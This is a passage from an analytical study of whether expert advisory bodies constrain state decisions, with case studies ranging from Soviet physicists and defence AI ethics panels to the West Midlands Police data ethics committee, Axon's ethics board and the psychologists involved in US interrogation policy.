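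Unlike Garwin, Sakharov could not take his objections to an independent legislature. His essay on peace and freedom appeared in a Dutch newspaper in July 1968, and he recalled in *Sakharov: Years in Exile* that he never entered his office at the laboratory again.

### Velikhov's group

Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was a loyal insider. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, helped bring him into the Politburo's working groups, according to Velikhov's colleague Roald Sagdeev in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. In 1983 Velikhov became the first chairman of the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Frank von Hippel, who worked with the group from the American side, thinks it was no accident that fusion physicists led the committee. He explains in Columbia University's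 *Frank von Hippel Oral History* that fusion was the most internationally open area of physics, so they already knew their foreign counterparts.

The group's first big subject was missile defence, after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, in March 1983. Members of the Academy met to discuss it within a month. Their earlier work on a similar proposal from a Soviet designer, Vladimir Chelomei, had prepared them well. They recommended against copying the Americans. The leadership came to favour an "asymmetric" response, meaning cheaper ways of getting missiles through a defence. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, wrote that the scientists had influenced this "to some extent". The summary printed with the article says without qualification that they persuaded the leadership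 to downplay missile defence, but Velikhov's own wording is easier to believe.

Soviet behaviour was less consistent than either version implies. Georgii Arbatov, the Kremlin's leading expert on the United States, later complained that Moscow's own propaganda against SDI had encouraged costly and unnecessary countermeasures. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan would not limit SDI. Podvig (2013) notes that reliable information about the Soviet response was scarce for a long time. The group's effect on missile defence cannot be determined.

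Velikhov also took credit for a moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons, which Andropov declared in August 1983. He said in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* (1997) that he had won it by talking to Sergei Akhromeev, a top Soviet general. Von Hippel agrees that talks between American and Soviet scientists helped. But both men were participants, and Andropov had his own reason to stop testing, since the Soviet Union already had such weapons and could hope to discourage American ones.

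The nuclear test moratorium offers better evidence, because Gorbachev announced his plan in advance. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019) recounts that he stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985 and said the pause would end at the end of the year unless the United States joined. Reagan did not join, yet Gorbachev kept extending the pause until February 1987. In the summer of 1986, Velikhov's group and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, set up seismometers near the test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan to show that outsiders could monitor a ban. That July, Gorbachev met a group of scientists who opposed testing, and in August he extended the moratorium again.

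The grade of "narrowed or delayed" applies only to the extensions of Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium, because others had already suggested the moratorium itself. Khrushchev had declared one in 1958, and the American cardiologist Bernard Lown, a leader of an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, was calling for a unilateral initiative in 1984. The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 probably influenced Gorbachev too, as Evangelista concedes, but Gorbachev had first extended the moratorium in January, before the accident.

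### Does central control help?

The Soviet cases fit Evangelista's theory fairly well. Khrushchev's refusal ended Sakharov's effort. Gorbachev's consent was enough to halt testing for eighteen months and to let foreigners bring seismic instruments into a region that Soviet officers wanted to keep closed. The American half of the seismic project went very differently. Senior officials in Washington disliked it, but junior ones approved exports of sensitive equipment fairly smoothly and then made difficulties over visas. Gorbachev also faced nothing like the Senate vote that blocked Clinton's test ban treaty.

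Britain shows the drawback of central control, which is that it helps whichever side the leader takes. British nuclear decisions were about as centralised as a democracy's can be, and the state carried them out efficiently, against Blackett's advice. West Germany fits the theory less well. Its physicists had many ways to make their case, including a government commission, a free press and a meeting with the chancellor. They failed because Washington controlled the weapons, a factor that a theory about the structure of one state largely leaves out.

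A leader's consent can also be short-lived. Khrushchev and Gorbachev both ended their moratoriums as easily as they had begun them. Checkel (1999) argues in *Institutional Dynamics in Collapsing Empires* that Gorbachev and his allies, who could command change from above, never built institutions to defend it. After 1991 more people could reach Russia's leaders, but fewer of their proposals became policy. The same loosening of control helped public protest. A mass movement in Kazakhstan did much to close the Semipalatinsk site permanently in August 1991, which Velikhov's group had never achieved.

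The theory's biggest gap is that it does not explain why a leader accepts advice. Snyder (1988) thought Gorbachev wanted cheaper military policies to help his domestic programme, and could adopt them because the army had lost political power. If so, he would have sought restraint even without Velikhov, and the scientists mostly supplied the means of achieving it. Price thinks Evangelista's best reply is that scientists sometimes influenced Soviet leaders even when telling them the opposite of what they wanted to hear.

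The records are too thin to settle this. *The paradox of state strength* cites Central Committee files on scientists' contacts with the West from 1957 and 1960, but for how such contacts worked in the 1980s it relies on a conversation with Sagdeev. Much of the rest comes from memoirs and from interviews with Velikhov and other participants, who had good reason to remember their advice as decisive. British files are fuller but omit some sensitive remarks. The Cabinet Office's minutes, for example, leave out Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin's demand in 1946 for a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". The remark became public only in 1982, when a scientific adviser who had been in the room repeated it on television.

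## The records of ethics boards and advisory committees

Ethics boards and advisory committees have recently begun to leave more regular records than the Soviet physicists did. Several publish their minutes or opinions soon after they meet, so researchers don't have to wait for memoirs. These documents mostly record what a board advised, and much less often what the government did next.

### What the American figures count

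The United States government collects figures on whether agencies follow their advisers. The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees federal advisory committees and must review each one every year. According to GSA's *Annual Comprehensive Review (ACR) Reports*, the database behind this review covers costs, members, meetings and recommendations. GSA's performance measures have included the number of recommendations that agencies accepted and the estimated value of the advice.

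The committees supply these numbers, and GSA adds them up by agency and for the whole government. Each committee reports the approximate percentage of its recommendations that the agency has carried out or will carry out, so planned actions count the same as completed ones. When GAO, Congress's auditor, checked the database's cost figures for 11 committees in 2017 and 2018, about 29 per cent of the entries did not match the agencies' own records. The check did not cover adoption, but costs should be easier to get right than a rough estimate of how much advice an agency has followed.

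Even an accurate adoption rate would be a poor measure of constraint. Suppose an agency accepts 18 of one committee's 20 recommendations, but its staff had already planned to do all 18. It rejects nine of a second committee's ten recommendations but cancels a surveillance programme because of the tenth. Only the second committee constrained the government, even though its adoption rate was 10 per cent and the first committee's was 90 per cent. A committee can also raise its adoption rate by recommending only what officials are likely to accept. Adoption rates might help to identify agencies that ignore their advisers altogether, but judging constraint requires examining individual decisions.

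### The Pentagon's AI principles

Measured by adoption, the Defense Innovation Board was very successful. In 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis asked this advisory board, chaired by the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for military AI. After 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings, the board published its principles on 31 October 2019 (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). It proposed that AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon adopted all five principles in February 2020, for both combat and other uses.

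The Pentagon softened the Defense Innovation Board's wording. The board's *AI Principles* defined "equitable" as taking deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. In the version described in the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, the department would only "minimize" such bias. The board also wanted people or automatic controls to be able to shut down a system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but the Pentagon dropped the reference to escalation.

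It is hard to find a new binding procedure that came from any of the five principles. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, gives the principles some formal weight by requiring AI in such weapons to be consistent with them. "Governable" comes closest to a specific engineering rule, because the directive also requires that a weapon stop or request human input if it cannot complete an attack as its operators intended. But the Pentagon had already imposed that rule in 2012, four years before the board was created.

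No plan to field an AI system is known to have changed because of the Defense Innovation Board's AI principles, so their effect on deployment is unclear. Their value as reassurance is easier to see. The Pentagon asked for them in the year Google's employees turned against Project Maven, and Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) reported that they were partly meant to show potential partners in Silicon Valley that military leaders took ethics seriously. *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, welcomed the principles but warned that the real challenge would be carrying them out. Later leaders had other priorities, and a Pentagon memo of January 2026 called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts.

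The Pentagon still has advisory boards, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has filled or created several of them. In mid-2026 he appointed 15 people to the Defense Policy Board, which dates from 1985. The chairman is the former trade negotiator Robert Lighthizer, the vice chairman is a former senator, and the members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI and defense companies. *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (sUAS News, 2026) reprints the official list. In September Hegseth set up a Homeland Defense Board and made himself chairman (Seck, *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*, 2026). In October the Pentagon announced another committee, on troops' health and performance (Kime, *Pentagon creates advisory council on human performance, health*, 2026). These boards may give useful advice, but the Homeland Defense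 Board can hardly give Hegseth an independent second opinion while he chairs it.

### Britain's defence panel

The British panel on military AI is even further from individual decisions. The Ministry of Defence set it up in 2021 to advise on, scrutinise and challenge the principles and policies behind its use of AI. The panel is not a formal board and has no authority to make decisions. A senior ministry official chaired it for most of its existence. In the terms of reference, the Ministry of Defence (2020) said that it had to guide responsible innovation, but also to demonstrate British values abroad and keep the trust of its industrial partners.

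The panel's members come from the armed forces, industry, universities and campaign groups. They helped write the five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. Drone Wars' *Military AI* (2023) noted that the ministry left the panel's terms of reference out of that document and called the panel "an informal advisory board". Drone Wars is a British group that campaigns against armed drones, but one of the panel's own members was nearly as critical.

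In 2023, the member gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on AI in weapons. Drone Wars' *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) quotes her saying that "so far, all we have done is to be provided with a draft" and to comment on it. She said the panel, which met for an hour and a half at a time, "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues.

The Lords inquiry seems to have made the panel more open. At the sixth meeting, in September 2023, officials said they wanted to publish the minutes and mentioned the growing interest in the panel's work (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2023). In January 2024 members discussed the Lords' report and called its focus on the panel's transparency helpful (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2024). At the tenth meeting, in February 2025, the chair noted that publication was now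 routine (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025*, 2025). The eleventh meeting did not take place until December, this time under the ministry's chief scientific adviser (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). With only two ninety-minute meetings in a year, the panel cannot review many weapons.

The British principles became internal rules in November 2024, when the ministry issued JSP 936, a set of requirements for all its AI. According to the summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the ministry's AI must comply with the law and match the five principles, and the rules also cover ethics governance, safety and testing. This is a clearer path from advice to procedure than the American one, but it doesn't show that the panel constrained the ministry. The panel was commenting on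 the ministry's own drafts, and nobody has published what those drafts contained before the panel saw them, so we can't tell what the panel changed.

### France's defence ethics committee

France's committee publishes longer and more reasoned opinions. Armed forces minister Florence Parly created it in January 2020 with 18 civilian and military members. Its first opinion, published that December, ran to about thirty pages and covered "augmented soldiers", whose bodies or minds are improved with drugs, implants or other techniques. The French military's research institute, IRSEM (2021), called the opinion a fundamental step in understanding the subject.

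The committee accepted research on augmentation but set limits. It ruled out, for example, genetic changes and anything that would threaten a soldier's free will or return to civilian life. Parly took the same position when she presented the opinion in a speech published by the Ministère des Armées. She preferred equipment that stayed outside the body, such as a chip in the uniform rather than under the skin. But she said that invasive augmentation was not on the French forces' agenda, so the committee had prohibited something the ministry was not planning to do.

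On 29 April 2021 the committee addressed lethal weapons, distinguishing fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own rules for using force, from weapons with some autonomous functions that a human commander could still override. According to SD Québec (2021), the committee objected that fully autonomous weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must control its armed forces, and violate military ethics, and that they could not be guaranteed to respect the laws of war. The committee advised France to give up fully autonomous weapons but said this should not stop the country from developing the partially autonomous kind.

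According to ActuIA, a French publication on AI, the ministry promised to study the opinion and condemned fully autonomous weapons in the same statement. It could condemn them immediately because this was already its policy. In April 2019, before the committee existed, Parly had said in a speech that France refused to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. EGE's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a report from a French school of economic warfare, says the opinion "consolidated" the French position, which is about right. The committee had no effect on the decision to forgo fully autonomous weapons, but it may have made partly autonomous ones easier to justify, since the ministry could now cite an ethics committee that approved of them under conditions.

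The scope of the opinion also mattered. In its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*, the Comité d'éthique de la défense set aside software that helps people make decisions but is not itself a weapon. The committee acknowledged that such software raised ethical questions, but thought these belonged in a separate discussion. That left out AI that recommends targets to a human officer, which armies were much closer to adopting than fully autonomous weapons. Parly had asked for a separate opinion on the soldier's digital environment that January, so the committee did not ignore digital technology altogether.

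### West Midlands Police

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, offers much better evidence because outsiders can follow individual projects through its ethics committee. The force created a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build statistical and AI tools. The following year, the force and the police and crime commissioner (PCC), the elected official who oversees it, set up a committee of volunteers with backgrounds in law, computing, ethics and community work. The committee can recommend approving a project, approving it with minor or major amendments, rejecting it, or requesting more information, but the chief constable makes the decision.

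The committee reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. According to *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, by the committee's chair, Oswald (2022), 13 came from the lab, four from a national police data project and one from the Home Office, the interior ministry. Nobody publishes a total of the verdicts, but the minutes suggest that outright rejection is rare. According to the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2023), the committee considered seven projects at its September 2023 meeting. It let one proceed, approved one with minor amendments, asked for more information on five and rejected none.

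An ethics committee can delay a project without rejecting it by asking for more information. The West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020) records that in July 2020 members voted unanimously to do this with a model that would forecast knife crime by area. They wanted to know how the lab would check its data for bias and whether the forecasts would lead to aggressive policing. They made the same request about a similar model for violent crime. At that meeting the lab also reported that it had dropped a third project, which tried to predict violence from reports of community tension, because the data did not support it, so that cancellation is not evidence of the committee's influence.

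The strongest case for the committee's influence is Most Serious Violence, a model developed in the national data project to identify people likely to commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. The committee advised against the model, which did not proceed. Its main objection was that the predictions were too poor. Oswald gives the model's precision as 38 per cent at best, so at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would have been flagged wrongly. The members also thought there were too few safeguards against coercive police action.

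Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, interviewed 26 people, including ten committee members and six from the police and the lab. One police interviewee recalled that the committee kept telling the team that a claimed success rate of 54 per cent was not good enough. A coding error had inflated that figure, and the real rate was much lower. The interviewee said the force had shelved the project "partly" because of these problems. The outcome deserves the grade "changed", though the error might have ended the project anyway.

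The committee also influenced a tool that estimates which known offenders will commit seriously harmful crimes over the next two years. Members worried about its use of stop-and-search records, because officers stop some ethnic groups far more often than others. The lab removed records of searches that had found nothing. A police interviewee said this had not made the model less accurate, so the force gave up very little.

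A limit that hindered the force more proved harder to keep. The tool excluded people whom the police suspected but had not charged. By late 2022 the lab's evaluation found that the tool's precision had fallen to 38 per cent, though its overall accuracy was 92 per cent. (Accuracy can stay high when few people go on to commit such crimes, because it includes everyone the tool correctly leaves unflagged.) The evaluation recommended adding suspects to the data. Some members objected that this would undermine the presumption of innocence and flag many more people, and the two sides were still discussing it in June 2024. This fits the bargaining illustration, in which a government accepts restrictions that hinder it little and resists those that hinder it more. The effect so far counts as "narrowed", but offender managers seldom used the tool.

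Oswald and colleagues found no comment in the minutes on the fall in precision, which raises doubts about how closely volunteers can follow a model after they have approved it. They also found no public record of whether the force had followed each recommendation. One member they interviewed thought the committee improved almost everything it saw, while another said the lab sometimes made changes that missed the point. Oswald, the study's lead author, has chaired the committee since it began. She acknowledged in the earlier paper that critics might think her too close to it, though the study includes a good deal that is unflattering.

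The records also include refusals. In 2020 the committee complained that having "no plans" to share a modern slavery model's results with immigration authorities was not a promise never to share them. In its published replies, the project team said only that the model was a police tool. It also declined to get outside legal advice (West Midlands PCC, *Ethics Committee*, 2020).

The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, with a wider remit. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. After members objected, the designers made it tell callers that they were not talking to a person and added a way to reach a human. The force then put the chatbot into service. This was a real but modest improvement, at least by the panel's own account. Members also sent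 back a model for identifying dangerous stalkers because it might produce too many errors. They had raised the same objection in September 2023, so their request for more information had delayed the model by at least several months.

In December 2025 West Midlands Police said it was using four machine learning models. The ethics committee also helps to make such tools acceptable. Oswald wrote that it gave "a certain level of validation" to projects that went ahead, and in the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) the commissioner's office credited the committee for the fact that the area had faced few concerns about police AI. The committee both legitimised and constrained the force's use of these tools, since the force could cite its approval partly because the committee sometimes withheld it.

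### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable or fair enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) cites the company's restraint as an example of the board's influence. But in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list.

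In the spring of 2022, Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. The members voted 8–4 against it, according to their statement, quoted by AI News. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a much bigger plan to place armed drones and live surveillance cameras in schools and other likely targets. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, told The Markup that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board first (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)). The members said that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them (Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022)).

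Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The board's vote had not stopped Smith, but public criticism and the resignations did within days of his announcement. Their effects are hard to separate, since the resignations made news because the plan was already notorious. Members could also resign only once, and those who left could not object from inside when Axon bought a military drone maker the following year.

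Both decisions were Axon's, not a government's. Some police forces might have bought the armed drones or the face-recognition cameras, but none is known to have had a firm plan to buy them. The board changed what Axon offered in 2019, and its members helped change it again in 2022, but the board's effect on any government's decision cannot be determined.

### Which powers go with changed decisions

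| Board | Sees projects early? | Can block them? | What it publishes | Who appoints members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board | No, it wrote general principles | No | Recommendations | The Pentagon |
| British defence panel | No, mainly draft policies | No | Minutes, since the Lords inquiry | The ministry |
| French defence committee | No, broad questions | No | Full opinions | The minister |
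| West Midlands committee | Often, if the police submit them | No | Most papers and minutes | The commissioner's office |
| Axon board | Sometimes | No | Some reports and the resignation statement | The company |

Of the four features, only seeing projects early is clearly associated with changed decisions. The West Midlands and Axon boards both considered particular products before deployment, and both can cite plans that changed. The three defence bodies dealt with principles or broad categories of weapon, and none can cite a system that its government dropped or altered as a result. This fits the theory of verifiable evidence, since a member who sees a particular model can ask for its error rate.

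Five boards are too few to establish much, however. The two successful ones both dealt with police technology, which is less secret than weapons and easier to give up. Influence on a named project is also easier to detect than influence on a general policy, so the defence boards may have had effects that went undetected.

All five boards published something, so publication does not distinguish the successful ones from the others. It does let outsiders check what a board advised, and it gave the Axon resignations their force. Independent appointment is even harder to judge. The West Midlands commissioner is at least separate from the police force, while the French committee's members have included a serving engineer from the government's arms procurement agency. Such ties make a board's agreement less informative, as they did with the American psychologists' task force on interrogation.

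None of the boards had formal power to block anything, so their records cannot show how much a veto would add. The West Midlands committee may briefly have had something close to a veto. A police interviewee complained to Oswald and colleagues that finished tools were sitting unused while the lab waited for the committee's permission. The interviewee called this "just wrong" because the decision belonged to the chief constable.

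## Inquiries and experiments on whether expert involvement lends legitimacy

West Midlands Police could point to its ethics committee when people worried about police AI. Memos, emails and inquiries can show why officials wanted experts involved and how they cited them. Such records may prove that officials used experts as cover, but not that doing so convinced anyone. To find out whether it did, researchers have to compare people who heard about an expert endorsement with people who did not.

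### Stimson's defence of the atomic bomb

In February 1947, former Secretary of War Henry Stimson published *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* in Harper's Magazine. James Conant, who had served on the Interim Committee, had urged him to answer critics of the bombings. Stimson named the committee's members and quoted its Scientific Panel, which had seen "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But he wrote that he had reached his conclusions independently of the committee, and that he took responsibility for the recommendation to President Truman.

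By Stimson's account, the advice made the decision easier to defend but did not produce it. The decision may also have needed little defending, since Gallup found in August 1945 that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing. The article may have stopped that support from eroding, but polls can't isolate the effect of one quotation.

### Psychologists in the interrogation memos

Expert involvement mattered more to the legal justification for the CIA's interrogations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 the agency wanted to use ten harsh techniques on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. The techniques included sleep deprivation and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth covering a bound prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), a secret memo to the CIA from the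 Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, approved all ten.

The federal law against torture covers mental suffering only if someone specifically intends to cause "prolonged mental harm" through certain acts, such as a threat of imminent death. The lawyers accepted that waterboarding was such a threat. They concluded that it was lawful anyway, because the CIA expected no harm lasting months or years, and interrogators who honestly believed this would lack the necessary intent. They wrote that interrogators could show an honest belief by relying on the advice of experts.

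The CIA had collected plenty of such advice. It had consulted outside psychologists, who knew of no long-term harm from the techniques, and had prepared a psychological profile of Zubaydah. It also cited the military's survival schools, which use similar methods to prepare American troops for capture. Between 1992 and 2001, instructors had withdrawn only 0.14 per cent of 26,829 Air Force trainees (about 37 people) for psychological reasons.

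This evidence was weaker than it looked. The official who supplied the Air Force figures had no experience with the waterboard, so for that technique the lawyers relied mainly on what psychologists and others reported from Navy training. Trainees also know the exercise will end soon and that nobody means to injure them. The lawyers conceded this difference in a later memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2005), but still approved the techniques.

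The 2005 memo gave health professionals a larger role. Medical and psychological staff had to examine each detainee and confirm that they did not expect a technique to cause severe pain or suffering. They also monitored the interrogations and could stop them. According to the CIA, their first assessments had already ruled out some or all of the techniques for certain detainees. If so, the staff restrained particular interrogations while helping to make the whole programme look lawful.

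The Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy* credits psychologists' involvement with enabling the Justice Department to issue these opinions. Their involvement certainly helped, but the lawyers had other arguments. For example, they thought most of the techniques did not come close to causing severe pain, and they might have approved those without any psychologists. The waterboard would have been harder to approve because much of the argument for it depended on the CIA's belief that it caused no lasting harm.

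### The 2005 task force

The Pentagon also used psychologists in interrogations, at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. In November 2004 the New York Times reported on a leaked Red Cross document alleging that psychologists at Guantánamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". The American Psychological Association, the profession's main body, responded by setting up a task force on ethics and national security.

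The association later hired a law firm to investigate. The firm's report, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), described how the association chose the members. About 70 per cent of the 111 nominees had no military or government job. But six of the nine voting members worked for the Defense Department, and the non-voting chair posted messages that the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had written.

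The task force met for two and a half days in June 2005. Michael Wessells, an expert on children in war zones, wanted it to adopt the definitions of abuse in the Geneva Conventions and specify which techniques were prohibited. The Defense Department members would not accept limits stricter than American law, which the administration was then interpreting very narrowly. An early draft would have barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, though with a broad exception for preventing violence. Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist, replaced that passage with a reminder that a detainee might be innocent or know nothing useful.

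The American Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) prohibited psychologists from taking any part in torture or in "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment", and required them to report such acts. But it approved of psychologists advising interrogators, describing them as "in a unique position" to help keep the process "safe and ethical for all participants". It did not specify whether sleep deprivation or painful postures counted as degrading treatment, although this was the main issue in dispute.

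The claim about safety had some basis. People with complete power over a prisoner tend to become harsher unless somebody stops them, and psychologists are trained to notice this. But the task force also wanted psychologists to help interrogators get answers, so the same psychologist was supposed to assist an interrogator and tell him when he had gone too far, with no clear rule to point to. Hoffman and colleagues, who are usually measured, called this theory "either naïve or intentionally disingenuous".

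The association's board declared an emergency and adopted the report by email within a week. The association's president, Ronald Levant, explained that psychology was getting "pretty well trashed in the media". The Pentagon was eager too. A staff member wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's assistant would be waiting by the fax machine.

### What Hoffman found, and the objections

Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 148 people and read a very large collection of emails. They concluded that Behnke and other association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to produce guidelines that restricted the department no more than its own rules did. The association mainly wanted to please the department, a major employer and funder of psychologists. It also wanted good publicity and more room for the profession to grow.

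Banks had already written the test that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical, and effective" into a draft Army policy when he proposed it to the task force, and he worked with Behnke behind the scenes to get it adopted. The draft became official medical policy in 2006, and the Pentagon could then cite an independent professional body in support of rules that its own psychologist had largely written.

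The investigators concluded that the association's officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out more. But they did not uphold the worst accusation, that officials knew about the harsh interrogation programme or intended to support torture. Nor did they find that officials had been trying to help the Justice Department's legal argument. That argument was almost three years old when the task force met, so the task force can't have made it possible.

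Several of those the report criticised objected strongly. Banks complained that it was too much like a "prosecutor's argument to the grand jury", according to *Hoffman Report*, a Society for Military Psychology web page that collects military psychologists' responses. Four prominent psychologists named in the report published a long rebuttal. Hoffman and colleagues issued a revised report in September 2015.

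In the rebuttal, Banks and the others argued that the military had banned abusive interrogation by the end of 2004. If so, guidelines that matched military rules would not have permitted abuse. In a reply republished by Transcend, critics of the association said that commanders had kept authorising abuses after 2004 and that investigators had documented many more in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as abuse. When the investigators interviewed Banks ten years later, he still would not say that stress positions were always wrong, and suggested that holding a detainee in a push-up position might be acceptable. This supports the critics' view that the guidelines did not rule out methods that most people would call abusive. It does not prove that any interrogator used such a method because of the task force.

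The investigators also had limited access to Defense Department documents and staff, although the association opened its files to them. They could show why the association wanted to help the Pentagon, but they could show much less about how far senior officials depended on that help.

The task force is graded "no effect" as a constraint on interrogation. The Pentagon was already using psychologists in interrogations, and its representatives made sure that the new guidelines would not interfere.

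### Psychiatrists refuse, and psychologists withdraw

The Pentagon did use the psychological association's support to justify a policy. In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association, which represents medical doctors, barred its members from directly taking part in interrogations. On 6 June the Pentagon announced that it would normally seek advice from psychologists instead. William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, said that the psychologists' more favourable position had contributed to the decision, according to *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* in Psychiatric News.

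The psychiatrists' refusal is graded "moved to another supplier" because the work passed to psychologists. The change was incomplete, since the policy still let the military assign psychiatrists when it could not find qualified psychologists. With its endorsement, the psychologists' association helped its members win the job, which shows that an endorsement can affect a decision. But the endorsement probably did not determine whether interrogators would have professional advice at all.

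Many psychologists were not persuaded that their presence protected detainees. Scoop's 2007 briefing *How the Pentagon’s Inspector General Report Contradicts What the APA Has Said* used an official military investigation to attack the association's claims about safety. The following year, members voted that psychologists should not work where the government held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution. Behnke and Banks tried to limit the vote's effect. In February 2009 the association's council added "unlawful" to the title of the resolution implementing the vote. The Pentagon had just declared that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions, so military psychologists concluded that the resolution did not apply there.

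The association prohibited all involvement in national security interrogations in August 2015, a month after Hoffman and colleagues finished their report. It also barred psychologists from treating detainees at sites the United Nations had found in breach of human rights law, including Guantánamo. Psychiatric News reported that Nadine Kaslow, a former president of the association, apologised for its failure to listen to critics.

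This time the military had to respond, because many states use the association's ethics code when they license psychologists, and anyone who ignored the ban might lose their licence. In December General John Kelly, who oversaw Guantánamo, withdrew psychologists from work with detainees. As many as 12 had served there that year. Psychiatrists, specialist nurses and Navy medics took over the detainees' mental health care, while psychologists continued to treat American troops.

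The ban came too late to stop harsh interrogation at Guantánamo. President Obama had ended the Bush-era programmes in 2009, and the Miami Herald reported that by late 2015 the military said it held only voluntary interviews there. The ban's effect on interrogation is therefore graded "no effect", and its effect on detainees' mental health treatment "moved to another supplier". The change may have made some detainees worse off if they lost a therapist they trusted.

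Still, the Pentagon wanted the ban lifted. In a letter of 8 January 2016, it warned that the ban could make it harder to recruit and keep good psychologists. The ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations* reported that it also asked the association to confirm that its position was "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate". The distinction mattered because a policy would threaten psychologists' licences less than an ethical mandate would. The Pentagon had tolerated critical resolutions for years, but it responded within months to a rule that endangered its employees' careers.

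### Do endorsements change public opinion?

*Listening to the Generals* (2013), by James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver, used an experiment to separate the effect of military endorsements from people's existing views. The researchers told some Americans that senior officers supported a proposed use of force abroad, told others that the officers opposed it, and compared both groups with one told nothing about the officers' views. Military support raised public approval by about three percentage points, while opposition lowered it by about seven.

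These effects are modest but could matter in a close contest. If 48 per cent of the public supported an operation, the generals' approval would lift that to 51 per cent and their opposition would cut it to 41 per cent. The difference suggests that officials lose more when generals openly dissent than they gain when generals approve. If the same is true of other experts, a government has good reason to choose advisers who will at least keep quiet.

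This finding about generals may not apply to other experts. Americans have unusually high confidence in the military, and they may assume that generals know whether an operation will work. An ethics board offers a different kind of reassurance, and many people would not recognise its name. Survey respondents also hear the endorsement on its own, whereas in a real dispute they would probably hear from its critics too.

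A good experiment on military AI would describe the same system to everyone and vary only what they read about a review board. One group would read that the board had tested and approved the system, a second that it had objected, and a third nothing about a board. A fourth would read that the board had approved only general principles, as the Defense Innovation Board did. If the fourth group supported the system as much as the first, officials would be getting more credit than they deserve from vague endorsements.

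Even a large effect on opinion would not show that an endorsement made a deployment happen. To show that, researchers would need to find a proposal that was about to fail until experts endorsed it. A memo in which an official refused to proceed without a board's support would be good evidence, especially if the official went ahead after getting it.

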